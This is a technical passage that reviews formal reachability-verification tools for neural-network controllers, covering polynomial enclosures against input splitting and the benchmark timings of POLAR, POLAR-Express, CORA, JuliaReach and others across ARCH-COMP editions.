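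Verisig 2.0 also fits its category only between shrink wrappings, when it computes function enclosures. Each shrink wrapping replaces the current set with a box described by new variables.

The classification of CORA is the most debatable. Wang and colleagues argue that polynomial zonotopes are not function enclosures because they do not use the variables of the flowmap. By definition, a polynomial zonotope is only a set of points. But if each factor $\alpha_k$ starts as a coordinate of the initial box and keeps that meaning, fixing the factors selects an initial state and bounds the states it can lead to. The full representation includes a vector of labels for the factors, which could preserve this meaning. Whether an analysis is functional therefore depends on how it handles the labels and reduces the generators, as well as on its choice of sets.

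JuliaReach analyses the network with zonotopes and the plant with Taylor models, and converts between the two. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* identifies the loss of dependence in each conversion as the main difficulty.

A more informative description would give the degree of the dependence, the variables it involves, and the point where the tool discards it.

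### Higher order or more pieces

Polynomials have the advantage when the dependence is curved and the initial set is large. For example, the best linear enclosure of $x^2$ on $[-1,1]$ is $0.5 \pm 0.5$, while a quadratic is exact. Splitting the interval into ten equal pieces reduces the linear error to $\pm 0.005$, but splitting six coordinates this way would produce a million boxes.

Splitting is also harder in a closed loop than for a network in isolation. When α,β-CROWN checks an inequality over a set of inputs, it can discard each piece as soon as it has proved the inequality there. Reachability analysis has to propagate every piece of the initial set through all remaining control steps. Merging pieces would reduce their number but lose dependence information.

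For ReLU networks, splitting the input range can work better than raising the polynomial order. In the controller $u = \max(0,-x) - \max(0,x)$, linear bounds give an error of $\pm 0.5$ on $[-1,1]$. Bernstein polynomials reduce this to $\pm 0.25$ at order 2 and still leave about $\pm 0.04$ at order 100. Splitting the interval at zero makes the linear bounds exact, because neither neuron then has a kink inside a subinterval. In larger networks the kinks do not all fall at the same point, so the choice of split matters more. Li and colleagues describe a tool that can choose which coordinate to split by multiplying each coordinate's width by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound.

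A trained controller may also be nearly linear over the relevant set. For the cart, Dutta and colleagues print the quadratic polynomial that Sherlock fitted on an initial box 0.1 wide in each direction. Its linear terms make the control input vary by about 0.43. Its quadratic terms together contribute less than 0.0013, while the error bound is 0.0178, so dropping them would hardly matter. The regression may understate the curvature because it fits the linear terms first and penalises large coefficients, but the small error bound means it can't do so by much.

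Shen and Chou's results show that splitting helps but has limits. On one test, dividing the input set into eight pieces cut the average volume of the reachable set from 91.9 to 27.6. Longer quadrotor runs with a neural controller were harder. At five times the usual time span, the median computed volume was 18.6 times that of a set estimated by sampling, and splitting the three orientation angles lowered this ratio to 6.2. Splitting also reduced the share of runs with infinite volume from 42% to 24%. The medians exclude those runs.

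For a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, even 512 pieces reduced the width of the arm tip's horizontal range only from 0.84 to 0.74, while sampling gave a width of about 0.48. Shen and Chou did not run a higher-order version on the same problems, so these figures do not show how much polynomials would reduce the remaining excess width.

The two approaches can also be combined. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) derives bounds of order zero, one and two for smooth networks, gives conditions under which a higher order is provably tighter, and shows how to use the bounds while splitting the input set. The method applies to a network on its own. In a closed loop, the choice of order would also have to account for the plant's curvature and the number of control steps remaining for each piece of the input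 set.

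## Measured speed and tightness against other tools

POLAR's developers published two comparisons with other tools, one for POLAR in 2022 and a larger one for POLAR-Express. They ran every tool themselves in both comparisons. They also entered POLAR in the 2022 ARCH-COMP competition, where other teams ran their own tools on some of the same problems, so the competition results help to check the published comparisons.

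### The 2022 comparison

Huang and colleagues tested POLAR on 28 combinations of a plant and a controller. Of these, 24 come from Benchmarks 1 to 6, which are small systems with two to four state variables and four controllers each. The other four are an adaptive cruise controller, the quadrotor with a bang-bang controller, the twelve-variable quadrotor, and attitude control, in which a network turns a rigid body by applying torques about three axes.

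The main tools compared with POLAR were Sherlock, Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN\*, the improved version of ReachNN. Sherlock handles only ReLU networks, Verisig 2.0 only sigmoid and tanh networks, and ReachNN\* only controllers with a single output. The test computer had a six-core 2.2 GHz Intel i7 processor and 16 GB of memory. POLAR, Sherlock and Verisig 2.0 ran on one core, while ReachNN\* also used a graphics processor.

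POLAR solved all 28 problems. Huang and colleagues report that it was "on average 8x and up to 71x faster" than the second-fastest tool.

The factor of 71 comes from Benchmark 6, with a controller that has ReLU hidden layers and a tanh output. POLAR took 20 seconds and ReachNN\* took 1,413. The two times come from different computers, because ReachNN\* ran out of memory on the first one and Huang and colleagues moved it to a machine with 128 GB. ReachNN\* was the only other tool in the comparison that accepts this mix of activations. On the same plant, POLAR took 32 seconds to Verisig 2.0's 100 with a tanh controller, and 19 seconds to Sherlock's 35 with a ReLU controller.

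A few such cases also dominate the average. At least one rival succeeded on 24 of the 28 problems. Dividing the fastest rival's time by POLAR's gives a mean of about 9 for these problems, close to the reported 8, but the median is only about 3.6. The number of successful rivals makes a large difference:

| Rivals that solved the problem | Number of problems | POLAR's average lead over the fastest rival |
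|---|---|---|
| Two | 15 | 3.3 times |
| One | 9 | 19 times |

When only one rival can solve a problem, the second-fastest tool is often slow, so POLAR's average lead partly reflects how few tools could handle some of the problems. Among the 15 problems that two rivals solved, POLAR's lead ranged from 1.1 to 9 times.

POLAR's speed advantage over Verisig 2.0 was larger on systems with more state variables. For the cruise controller, POLAR took 312 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 5,045. For the quadrotor with the bang-bang controller, POLAR took 61 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 1,065.

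Only POLAR solved both attitude control and the twelve-variable quadrotor; the other tools solved neither. POLAR analysed all 50 control steps of the quadrotor in 1,271 seconds. Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours for the first three steps, and at the fourth its remainders for the control inputs reached $10^{15}$. NNV, which combines its own network analysis with CORA's plant solver, ran out of memory during the first step. In attitude control, POLAR analysed all 30 steps in 194 seconds. Verisig 2.0 crashed after a few steps. NNV split the state space extensively and reached step 25 before running out of memory.

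Huang and colleagues call their speedup factors lower bounds because some of the other tools stopped before finishing. Those runs have no final time, so they don't give an exact speedup. That POLAR completed its runs is therefore the clearest evidence for it on the hardest problems.

### POLAR-Express against six rivals

Wang and colleagues ran 30 problems, most of them from the earlier comparison, on a computer with the same specifications. They tested POLAR-Express against Verisig 2.0, CORA, JuliaReach, NNV, RINO and their own combination of α,β-CROWN with Flow\*. RINO encloses the plant's motion with polynomials in time whose coefficients are intervals.

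POLAR-Express was the only tool to give a definite result on every problem:

| Tool | Problems it could attempt | Proved or disproved |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 30 | 30 |
| CORA | 28 | 25 |
| JuliaReach | 28 | 18 |
| Verisig 2.0 | 18 | 14 |
| RINO | 17 | 12 |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow\* | 30 | 2 |
| NNV | 29 | 0 |

Of the 30 results for POLAR-Express, 26 are proofs and four are disproofs. CORA came closest to matching POLAR-Express, with two failures on small systems and one on the twelve-variable quadrotor.

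The next table gives the times in seconds for the six problems outside Benchmarks 1 to 6. The POLAR-Express times include the network and the plant. They come from the 12-thread version for every problem except the bang-bang quadrotor. A dash means the tool did not attempt the problem.

| Problem | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | CORA | JuliaReach | RINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 3.1 | 70 | – | – | crashed |
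| Cruise control | 2.75 | 1,980 | 3.7 | unknown | 10.1 |
| Bang-bang quadrotor | 13.1 | 961 | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 45.5 | unknown | 33.5 | 37.3 | crashed |
| Attitude control | 8.6 | unknown | 1.9 | 19.9 | 121 |
| Twelve-variable quadrotor | 529 | unknown | unknown | unknown | crashed |

α,β-CROWN with Flow\* returned unknown on all six problems, in one case after three hours. NNV returned unknown on the five that it attempted.

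For cruise control, POLAR-Express was 720 times as fast as Verisig 2.0. Both tools pass Taylor models through the network, so this result is relevant when choosing between their methods of controlling remainders. It is less useful for comparing POLAR-Express with all the tools, because CORA took only one second longer than POLAR-Express.

In attitude control, CORA was more than four times as fast as POLAR-Express. Both CORA and JuliaReach were faster than POLAR-Express on the docking problem. POLAR-Express was the fastest on 21 of the 30 problems, counting the faster of its single-threaded and 12-thread versions. CORA was the fastest on six and RINO on three.

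The type of activation explains much of this pattern. POLAR-Express was fastest on 11 of the 12 problems with ReLU hidden layers, which Verisig 2.0 and RINO cannot handle, but on just 10 of the 18 problems with only smooth activations.

Wang and colleagues write that POLAR-Express outperforms all existing tools in efficiency and tightness. But in their own timings it is not the fastest on nine problems, although the differences on small systems are at most a few seconds. In their discussion, they acknowledge that CORA is similarly fast and tight on some problems.

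### What the comparison says about tightness

Wang and colleagues compare tightness mainly through plots and give no widths or volumes. To compare speed, they adjusted each tool's settings so that the reachable sets would be similar in size, then compared running times. This is sensible because most of these tools can trade accuracy for time. When a tool could not handle a problem, they reported its result with the best settings they found.

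On systems with few state variables, the plotted sets of POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 almost coincide. On larger systems, Verisig 2.0 produced much larger sets or covered fewer control steps than POLAR-Express. The sets from NNV and from α,β-CROWN with Flow\* were often much larger too.

The plots do not include JuliaReach or RINO, which have their own plotting functions, so the evidence about their tightness is indirect. JuliaReach returned unknown for all eight controllers of Benchmarks 2 and 5, which Wang and colleagues attribute to large overapproximation errors. An unknown result shows that a set was too large for a particular target, but not by how much. Two tools that both prove a property may also have computed sets of very different sizes.

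### POLAR's times against its own earlier times

For networks without ReLU, single-threaded POLAR-Express is supposed to be identical to POLAR, and both comparisons describe the computer in the same terms. The times for sigmoid and tanh controllers should therefore be similar, but most of them are far apart:

| Problem | POLAR in 2022 | POLAR-Express, one thread | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, tanh | 312 s | 4.5 s | 69 |
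| Benchmark 6, tanh | 32 s | 0.75 s | 43 |
| Benchmark 1, sigmoid | 23 s | 1.1 s | 21 |
| Attitude control, sigmoid | 194 s | 10.6 s | 18 |
| Benchmark 3, sigmoid | 37 s | 7.9 s | 4.7 |
| Twelve-variable quadrotor, sigmoid | 1,271 s | 1,007 s | 1.3 |
| Benchmark 2, tanh | 3 s | 3.2 s | 0.9 |

The settings, the code or the problems must have changed. The settings are a likely cause because the polynomial order and the plant solver's time-step length both strongly affect running time. The code may also have changed, for example in the shared Taylor-model library, even if the algorithm stayed the same.

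Some problems may have changed as well. The 2022 comparison lists the Benchmark 4 properties as verified for the sigmoid and tanh controllers, but the later comparison lists both as disproved. Either the targets or controllers were different, or the earlier table lists disproofs as successes.

Most of the speedup on the attitude control problem predates POLAR-Express. POLAR took 10.5 seconds on this problem in the 2022 competition, almost the same as the later single-threaded time. Its developers used a different computer for the competition, but a faster processor alone is unlikely to explain an 18-fold difference.

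Verisig 2.0 also became faster between the two comparisons, but by much less than POLAR. It used one core in the first and several threads in the second, and its times fell by factors of 1.1 to 5.3. Its time for cruise control fell from 5,045 to 1,980 seconds. POLAR's time on this problem fell much further, so its lead grew from 16-fold to 720-fold with POLAR-Express.

Changes this large make a three- or fourfold lead hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues tuned every tool separately for each problem and published the settings. But developers usually know their own tool best, so a less familiar tool may have had room for a similar improvement.

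The competition includes problems from the comparison, run with settings chosen by each tool's developers, so it gives some evidence on this point. For attitude control, Wang and colleagues measured 1.9 seconds for CORA, and CORA's developers reported 1.6. For the cart with a rotating weight, the plant in Benchmark 6, CORA took 2.7 seconds with a sigmoid controller in the comparison and 11.4 seconds in the competition. These results give no sign that poor settings slowed CORA on the two problems.

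Wang and colleagues obtained only "unknown" results from NNV on Benchmark 6, but in the competition NNV's developers proved the same property for the controller with ReLU hidden layers and a tanh output. They split the initial set into 768 boxes, and the proof took 77 minutes, compared with 0.14 seconds for POLAR.

### JuliaReach's first run

JuliaReach's standard timing procedure runs each computation twice and reports only the second run's time. Wang and colleagues reported the first run's time instead, to treat all the tools equally. JuliaReach is written in Julia, which compiles functions when a program first uses them, so a first run can include a considerable delay.

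JuliaReach's measured times suggest a large fixed overhead. It took between 16.6 and 20.4 seconds on each of the 24 problems in Benchmarks 1 to 6, although they range from 10 to 60 control steps and from two hidden layers of 20 neurons to three of 100. POLAR-Express, running on a single thread, took between 0.03 and 7.9 seconds on the same problems.

Wang and colleagues found that memory allocation took up the largest part of JuliaReach's time on many problems, and they attribute the similar times to this. Compilation could still cause much of that allocation, since compiling also allocates memory.

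If the fixed overhead is the same for every problem, it can be at most 16.6 seconds, the shortest time in the table. Subtracting this from the 19.9 seconds for attitude control gives a rough estimate of 3.3 seconds, close to the 3 seconds JuliaReach's developers reported in the 2022 competition. The same subtraction leaves 20.7 seconds for docking, which would make JuliaReach faster than both CORA and POLAR-Express.

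The estimate is crude because different problems may require compiling different functions. The delay matters to someone who needs a single proof, since they have to wait for the first run. When an initial set is split into hundreds of boxes, the program can compile its functions once and reuse them for every box, so the times of later runs are more informative.

### The fault in CORA

The 2023 preprint by Wang and colleagues reports wrong results from CORA on two systems. On Benchmark 5, CORA's reachable sets and its simulations both differed from those of the other tools. On the twelve-variable quadrotor, CORA's reachable sets did not contain the simulated trajectories, so they could not be used to prove any property of the system.

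CORA's developers confirmed that the cause was an internal bug. In the journal version, Wang and colleagues write that they fixed the bug and updated their results. The quadrotor entry changed from an unsound result after 2,219 seconds to an unknown result after 20 of the 50 control steps and 2,297 seconds.

CORA's other entries, including the four for Benchmark 5, are identical in the two versions. Either the bug did not affect those verdicts and times, or Wang and colleagues did not repeat the runs. The journal version still mentions soundness issues in discussing CORA's performance, so CORA's results on Benchmark 5 are less certain than the rest.

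### POLAR in the 2022 competition

Four tools took part in the 2022 competition, and each team used its own computer. POLAR ran on an Apple M1 processor with 8 GB of memory, and CORA ran on an Intel i7 with 64 GB. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say the competition is not meant to rank the tools. The different computers also limit what one can conclude from small differences in speed.

The table shows the tasks in which the tools tried to prove that a property holds:

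| Problem | POLAR | CORA | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, ReLU | 1.9 s | 2.6 s | under 1 s | 18.6 s |
| Cart, ReLU, 3 × 100 | 502 s | 11.4 s | 34 min | not proved |
| Cart, sigmoid, 3 × 20 | 0.39 s | 11.4 s | 7 s | not proved |
| Cart, ReLU and tanh, 3 × 20 | 0.14 s | 12.4 s | 2 s | 77 min |
| Car with one layer of 500 ReLU neurons | 4.8 s | 3.9 s | 93 s | not proved |
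| Attitude control | 10.5 s | 1.6 s | 3 s | not proved |
| Twelve-variable quadrotor | 647 s | 3,943 s | not proved | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | not proved | not proved | not proved | not proved |

POLAR was by far the fastest tool on the two small cart controllers and the quadrotor. CORA was faster than POLAR on attitude control and much faster on the large cart controller. JuliaReach had to split the initial set for the large cart controller into 240 boxes, compared with 36 for POLAR.

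CORA's developers proved the quadrotor property without splitting the initial set, approximating the first layer of activations with quadratics and the later layers with straight lines. The later claim that only POLAR-Express could solve this problem is therefore true only of the runs by Wang and colleagues, unless the bug in CORA also affected the competition version. JuliaReach proved the property in 14 seconds for an initial set with a radius of 0.004, one hundredth of the required radius.

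Other competition problems involved properties that do not hold. POLAR disproved the properties for a pendulum, an airplane and two controllers of a double pendulum in 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. To do this, its developers started from a single state instead of the whole initial set. They skipped an aircraft collision-avoidance problem because POLAR's interface could not describe some of its dynamics.

POLAR's developers describe all their competition results as numerically conservative, which suggests that the program accounts for rounding errors. The papers about POLAR's algorithm don't discuss rounding errors.

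The docking problem in the competition was much harder than the one POLAR-Express solved. Both position coordinates ranged from 70 to 106, both velocity components ranged from $-0.28$ to $0.28$, and the controller had 256 neurons in each hidden layer. In the POLAR-Express comparison, the positions ranged only from 24 to 26, the velocities were fixed, and each hidden layer had 64 neurons.

POLAR's developers tried four small boxes at corners of the competition's initial set. The runs averaged 57.4 seconds each, and the developers found no violation but did not prove the property for the full set. Each box is 4 wide in each position and 0.04 wide in each velocity, so covering the whole set would take $9\times9\times14\times14 = 15{,}876$ boxes. Running them one after another at 57.4 seconds each would take about ten and a half days, even if every box could be verified.

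### Later editions without POLAR

POLAR did not take part in the next three competitions, which is unfortunate for comparisons because all the tools ran on the same hardware starting in 2023. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2023) introduced this change in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* to make the comparison fairer.

The other tools continued to improve. In *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) also give results for CROWN-Reach, which links linear bounds on the network to Flow\*. These are the results of CORA and CROWN-Reach on three of POLAR's problems:

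| Edition and tool | Quadrotor | Attitude control | Docking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, CORA | 358 s | 10.8 s | not proved |
| 2024, CORA | 215 s | 6.5 s | not proved |
| 2024, CROWN-Reach | 3,465 s | 3.3 s | no result listed |

CORA's time for the quadrotor fell from 3,943 seconds in 2022 to 358 seconds in 2023. The new computer is unlikely to explain the drop, because CORA got slower on attitude control, cruise control and the large cart controller. In 2023, its developers used a method that automatically refines the approximations of individual neurons. Straight-line approximations of all the neurons were not accurate enough to prove the property.

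CORA's time of 215 seconds in 2024 is less than half of the 529 seconds that POLAR-Express needed with 12 threads. The computers differ, so these times do not prove that CORA is now faster. But POLAR-Express may have lost its lead on the quadrotor, which was its most impressive result in the earlier comparison.

CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces and analysed them in parallel. Its proof took far longer than POLAR's proof and CORA's 2023 and 2024 proofs, but it is evidence that the property holds whether or not the bug affected CORA's 2022 result. CROWN-Reach needed only 3.3 seconds for attitude control, with no reported splitting.

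GoTube, another tool in the 2024 competition, took 7.9 seconds for the quadrotor. Its guarantee is statistical, with 90% confidence in these runs, so its time is not comparable to the time for a proof. On docking, it checked the safety property only for an initial set with half the required radius.

JuliaReach also reported shorter times on the shared hardware in 2023. It took 1 second on attitude control and 11 seconds to prove the quadrotor property for a much smaller initial set. It still could not prove the quadrotor or docking properties for the full initial sets.

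The 2025 edition used the same computer and problems as the 2024 edition. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the results as comparable to the previous year's, with slightly shorter times for CORA and NNV on selected problems. A new participant, immrax, treated the controllers as if they reacted continuously instead of holding each control input until the next reading. This led to different results on two problems, including attitude control, so immrax's results on those two cannot be compared directly with those of POLAR or the other tools.
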